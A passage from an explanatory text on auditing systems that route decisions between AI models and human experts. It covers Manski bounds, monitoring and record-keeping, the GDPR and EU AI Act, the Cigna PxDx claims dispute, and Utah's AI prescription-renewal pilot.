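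Weighting can't help with pairings that had no chance of occurring under the current rule, but the auditor can still calculate bounds on the proposed rule's overall accuracy. Suppose the proposed rule would create such pairings for 10% of cases, and the estimated accuracy on the other 90% is 94%. Overall accuracy would be 84.6% if every unseen pairing gave a wrong answer and 94.6% if every one gave a right answer. These limits, called Manski bounds, require no assumption about the unseen pairings except that their accuracy lies between 0% and 100%.

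Saveski and colleagues applied this approach to the conferences that randomised their reviewer assignments to deter collusion. They used two assumptions to narrow the bounds. Monotonicity means that if one reviewer-paper pair is at least as good as another on text similarity, bid and subject area, the reviewer's expertise should be at least as high. Smoothness means that pairs with similar values on these signals should have similar expertise. Both assumptions mostly held for the pairs that occurred, but nobody can check them for the rest.

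They also treated missing reviews in two ways. If a reviewer submitted nothing, they assumed the reason had nothing to do with the papers and filled in the average. If she submitted only some of her reviews, she might have skipped the papers she knew least about, so they calculated bounds for the missing reviews.

The evidence was strongest at TPDP, the 2021 workshop described earlier, where each paper received three reviews from a pool of 35 reviewers. Giving text similarity more weight increased reviewers' expertise, and the gain was significant even under the Manski bounds. Above a weight of 90%, the results became uncertain because too many of the pairings had been impossible under the original assignment, and models that predicted the missing ratings disagreed with one another.

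The study covered a stage of AAAI 2022 in which each paper got one senior reviewer. The Manski bounds were too wide to be useful, so the conclusions depend on the added assumptions. Expertise was clearly lower only when text similarity got 25% or less of the combined weight for text and subject area. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies in Computer Science*, a shorter account by Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, reports similar quality at 50% and 75%. The researchers also tested the method on rules designed to match reviewers with unsuitable papers, to check that it could detect bad assignments.

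The calculation assumes that one assignment doesn't affect the result of another, which can be false in routing. Ben got 95% right when he had 200 cases, but with 800 he may be tired or rushed. An operator should therefore introduce a promising rule gradually and measure Ben's accuracy again as his workload grows.

The same weighting can test a router's choice between model and expert without withholding an expert from anyone. The operator can pass a few random kept cases to an expert, which takes only the expert's time, and can learn how the model would have done on passed cases by storing its answers. Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical, and randomly keeping a case that needs an expert could indeed cause harm, but this test randomizes only which kept cases also go to an expert.

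### A monitoring routine

An operator can monitor both types of routing error by storing the model's answers to passed cases and continually auditing a sample of kept ones. She should group cases by kind and score, then compare the expert's accuracy with the model's in each group.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 8, as before, passing a group of cases to the expert is worthwhile when the expert is at least 8 percentage points more accurate than the model. The table uses this threshold.

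| What to check each month | Data needed | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed cases nearest the threshold | Model's stored answers, expert's answers, truth | Keep more cases if the expert's lead is clearly below 8 points |
| Kept cases nearest the threshold | Audit sample with expert's answers and truth | Pass more cases if her lead is clearly above 8 points |
| Kept cases far from the threshold | The same | Add a fixed rule or retrain if one kind has a high error rate |
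| Protected groups | Both sources, by group | Investigate if error rates differ clearly |
| Individual experts | Cases of the same kind or assigned at random | Check again, then adjust her estimates or workload |
| Share passed and waiting time | System log | Look for a change in the cases if either moves sharply |

Measuring the expert's lead over the model precisely takes more cases than many operators expect. Suppose that on the passed cases nearest the threshold, the model is right 85% of the time and the expert 90%. Her lead of 5 points is below the 8 needed to justify the reviews. But with 400 cases and independent errors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points, so her true lead could still exceed 8. Ruling that out takes about 1,000 cases.

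Frequent checks also cause false alarms. An operator who tests one measure every week at the 5% level can expect two or three alarms a year even if nothing has changed. If she tests each of 20 experts, she can expect one false alarm per round on average. She can require a second, fresh sample to confirm an alarm before she changes anything, but she shouldn't wait for that sample when the cause is obvious, such as a new scanner.

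The auditor needs a separate sample from each group. If a group makes up 2% of kept cases, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of its members. To put an upper limit of 1% on that group's error rate, the auditor needs to check about 300 of the group's cases and find no errors.

Software can also adjust the confidence threshold after each error. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending every case below the threshold to an expert and spot-checking a random share of the rest. The operator sets a target for the share of the model's errors that escape review. The method raises the threshold when a spot check finds an error and lowers it slightly when an expert finds an error in a case below it.

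Suppose the target is 10%, the router spot-checks 5% of confident cases, and the step size is 0.01. An error found by a spot check then raises the threshold by 0.17, while an error found in a case below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The increase is much larger partly because each error found by a 5% spot check represents about 20 errors among the confident cases.

The method guarantees that the expected share of escaped errors will be close to the target, without any assumption about the data or the confidence scores, but only after the model has made many errors. With these settings, the gap from the target is at most 120 divided by the expected number of model errors. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 2 points therefore takes 6,000 expected errors, or 50,000 cases for a model that is wrong on 12% of them. In experiments, the results were usually close to the target much sooner, though two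 of the three versions slightly exceeded it on a set of 1,361 chatbot responses.

Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer corrects every model error. With real experts, the method limits the errors in unreviewed cases, but the operator still has to measure how many errors remain after review.

Changing the threshold also changes the mix of cases that experts see. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their cases, possibly because a long run of identical answers led them to switch wrongly. The mammogram readers described earlier showed the opposite pattern and missed more cancers when cancer was rare. An operator can't predict which way accuracy will shift, so she should measure it again after each change rather than use the old estimates to set the next threshold.

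## Records, outside checks and legal duties

An audit depends on what the operator recorded when each case was decided. Some legal rules also require a person to take a real part in a decision, and an operator can prove that only with records that show what the person saw and did.

### What to store for each case

Suppose a customer complains in March that a shop declined her purchase in November. Since then, the shop has updated its model and lowered the threshold for passing a case from 0.60 to 0.50. An auditor needs these records to reconstruct the original decision, because running the purchase through today's system would only show how the shop would handle it now.

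| Record | Audit question |
|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it | Were the data correct and complete? |
| Model and router versions | Can the auditor reproduce the score? |
| Score and the model's answer, on passed cases too | Would the model have done better than the expert? |
| Threshold and fixed rules in force | Did the router follow its own rules? |
| Chance of selection, if any step was random | How much weight should the case get in an estimate? |
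| Experts available, with their remaining capacity | Was a better expert free? |
| Expert chosen | Does she err more than colleagues on similar cases? |
| What the expert saw | Did she have the facts, and could the model's answer have swayed her? |
| When she opened the case and when she decided | Did she have time to review it? |
| Decision and reason | Did she change the model's answer, and why? |
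| Outcome, its source and its date | Was the decision right? |

Operators can easily overlook the list of available experts. If Ben gets a case wrong that Ana would probably have got right, the router made a mistake if Ana was free. If she had already reached her limit, the shop may have too few analysts. The record of who decided the case doesn't show whether Ana was free.

A log of sign-off times can be misleading too. A doctor who signs off 100 cases in two minutes may have approved them unread, or she may have spent the previous hour reading them. The software should therefore also record when she opened each file.

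Complete records conflict with privacy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. An operator can store a link to a scan instead of a second copy, and replace the expert's name with a code that her manager can't trace to her. But early deletion can make an audit impossible. Interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial appeared over two years, so a hospital that deleted its routing logs after six months would be unable to connect most of these cancers to the original decision.

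Timing data are the most sensitive for staff, for the same reasons given earlier for records of individual accuracy. They are also easy to distort. If managers question anyone who spends less than a minute on a case, people will leave files open for a minute. An operator can limit both problems by reporting times for the whole team and examining individual times only in an audit sample or a dispute.

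### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

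The Article 22 test applies to each decision. A lender whose model decides 80% of loan applications can't satisfy it for those applications by pointing to the officers who decide the other 20%.

Passing a case to an officer isn't always enough to keep an AI system's output from counting as an automated decision. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

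Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Suppose a lender sends every application with a low score to an officer, who sees only the score and needs a manager's permission to approve a loan. This design doesn't meet the guidelines. It probably would if the officer saw the whole application, had time to read it and could approve it herself, provided that she used that power.

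An auditor who counts how often the officer overrules the model also needs to know the model's error rate to judge whether she is catching its mistakes. Suppose she agrees with 98% of the refusals the model proposes. She may have caught every mistake if 2% of those refusals are wrong, but at most a fifth of the mistakes if 10% are wrong. Alternatively, the auditor can slip in some cases where the proposed refusal is known to be wrong and count how many the officer catches.

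People can also ask how a decision was reached. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A lender that didn't record which model version and threshold it used would struggle to give that explanation.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets more specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

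Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a European lender's main legal test for human involvement is Article 22 of the GDPR.

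The logging duty also covers less than the table above. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Other systems could probably comply without recording which experts were free or what the reviewer saw, so an operator who wants to audit the routing has to log more than the article requires.

The Act may apply to a router because of its effect on staff. Its high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A router that assigns purchases according to each analyst's past accuracy could therefore be high-risk, even though the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category. The employer would then have to tell the analysts and their representatives before using the router.

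### Cigna and the doctor's signature

A well-known American dispute over human involvement concerns PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system that the health insurer Cigna uses to review claims. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

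Reviewing 60,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 20 hours. At one minute each, it would take 1,000 hours, more than there are in a month, so one doctor could not have spent even a minute on each of those claims.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a later court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said the software identifies claims whose diagnosis codes don't meet the company's coverage policy and sends them to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the code, the policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors can reverse a denial on appeal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

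Cigna describes this as an ordinary routing design in which the software approves the claims that match and passes the rest to a doctor. The dispute is about what the doctors do with those claims. Cigna has a point that checking a code against a list takes little time, and looking at the code for longer wouldn't improve the decision. But a patient may have a good medical reason that the code doesn't show, which a doctor can find only by looking beyond it.

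Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal district court in Sacramento considered plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. It rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court found that doctors could not even oversee the algorithm if they really spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

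The ruling let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the policyholders hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. At this stage the court had to assume that their allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Cigna broke the law. But the routing records already affected who could sue. Three people could not because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their claims (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

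After the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), two named policyholders remain in the case, and only one still has a claim under California law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the policyholders to ask to represent a wider class. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

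### Rules on denials since 2023

California's SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the care. The state regulator must also be able to inspect the tool.

In 2025, Arizona passed a law requiring an insurer's medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually and use independent judgement. Texas went further and barred automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". If software proposes a denial and a doctor examines the case herself before confirming it, the process could meet Arizona's rule but might still break the Texas one. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, require a physician or another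 health professional with suitable expertise to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, a note by the insurance broker NFP, cites a US Senate committee report that linked claims software to a surge in denials of post-hospital care.

ERISA, a federal law, overrides many state laws that affect employers' health plans, so state rules of this kind might have had little force over those plans. The district court held that California's older rule survives because it regulates insurance. The court reasoned that the rule stops people from buying a cheaper policy under which someone other than a clinician decides medical necessity.

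These rules restrict denials but leave insurers free to automate approvals. The safest routing design for an insurer therefore lets the software approve claims but sends every possible denial to a clinician, regardless of the software's confidence in either case. Chow's rule gives a similar result if a wrongful denial does far more harm than a wrongful payment.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

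In a prescription renewal, approval is the risky decision. Utah is testing a system from the company Doctronic that can renew prescriptions for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

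Most of the limits on the AI are fixed rules. The Utah Department of Commerce explains in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Medical Economics (2026) also lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions as reasons to refer a case. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

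Physician review is scheduled to shrink in three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample.

Published accounts disagree about when full review ends. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says that phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes full review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. With 20 classes, that would mean 5,000 fully reviewed renewals instead of a few hundred. The state's letter gives no number, only a requirement that the system show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase.

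Utah has published results for the first five months, all from phase one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. The table shows these results per 1,000 requests.

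| | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with passing the case on |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case on | 87 | 193 |

Despite the 91% agreement, the table shows that the AI failed to pass on 65 of the 258 cases where a physician wanted to do more, or about a quarter. In phase three, most of those renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, though many might do no harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that disagreements had been rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that it knew of no serious safety incidents. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

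The results may be too favourable. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new headache, the reviewer might not know about it. The patient's medical record is therefore important, and the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to it.

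In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every prescription renewal. That reason applies only to phase one, because from phase two onwards the patient may have taken the medicine before anyone reviews the decision.

Utah's design also differs from Cigna's in how it treats refusals. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a patient whom the AI turns down can get a free video consultation with a doctor. The reporter's own request, for a normally eligible drug, went to a doctor this way. Because a person deals with the refusals, an auditor should mainly check how many unsafe renewals the AI approves itself.

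### Who checks the operator

An organisation's own auditors, an outside firm that it pays and a regulator see different things and have different reasons to look hard.

| Auditor | What they can see | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | All stored records, and the staff who built and use the system | Wants to prevent costly failures, but reports to the managers whose work it criticises |
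| Auditor paid by the company | Whatever the contract allows | Has a reputation to protect, but wants the company to hire it again |
| Regulator with access to data | Whatever the law lets it demand, often from several companies | Doesn't depend on the company's fees, but may have few specialists and political goals of its own |

Letting a company choose and pay its auditor is a well-documented risk outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and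 the factories polluted less as a result.

Utah's oversight of Doctronic shows that a regulator can also have mixed motives and incomplete data. The state's Department of Commerce oversees the project's safety, but Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes the department's head describing the project as a way to encourage innovation. The state says it has no financial interest in Doctronic. The state's AI office has relied mainly on monthly reports from the company, and the two agreed to change what data the company would collect as the pilot went on. The office has since started an independent review.

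A company's own tests may also measure an easier task than the one its system will do. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The 91% agreement in the pilot came from a different task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and only the pilot figure is of much use in judging how well the system handles renewals.

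Better access would help these auditors more than a longer report from the operator. The auditor should choose the random sample herself, from a log that the operator can't edit, and send the sampled cases to experts who don't work for the operator. In Utah, outside physicians could question some of the patients again without seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Does mandatory review add safety?

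Supporters of mandatory review argue that even routine cases can contain something unexpected. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician can judge whether the drug caused it. The pilot's figures partly support this argument, since physicians wanted more information first in 9% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal. A named reviewer also gives the patient someone who can answer questions and reverse the decision.

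Critics reply that a reviewer without enough time or information can do little more than approve the system's output. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people with limited control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agencies and vendors behind them.

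The mammography experiment described earlier supports the critics' doubts, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Review can also cause harm by delaying care. Medical Economics gives the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't get an appointment for three weeks.

Blame for an error can shift from an AI company to the physician who reviews its system's decisions, even when no one intends it. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a commentary summarised by TechTarget, found the Utah contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. However, the company has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. If a reviewing physician had approved the prescription renewal, the company could argue that the error was the physician's.

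Both sides can be right, because a review requirement adds safety only if the operator pays for the time it takes. Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims in the Cigna report would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 14 doctors working full time for two months. At the reported 1.2 seconds per claim, the reviews took 100 hours. A regulator that requires review could also require the operator to publish its reviewers' caseloads and the share of planted errors they catch. If they catch almost none, the operator should be responsible for the decisions, regardless of who signed them.
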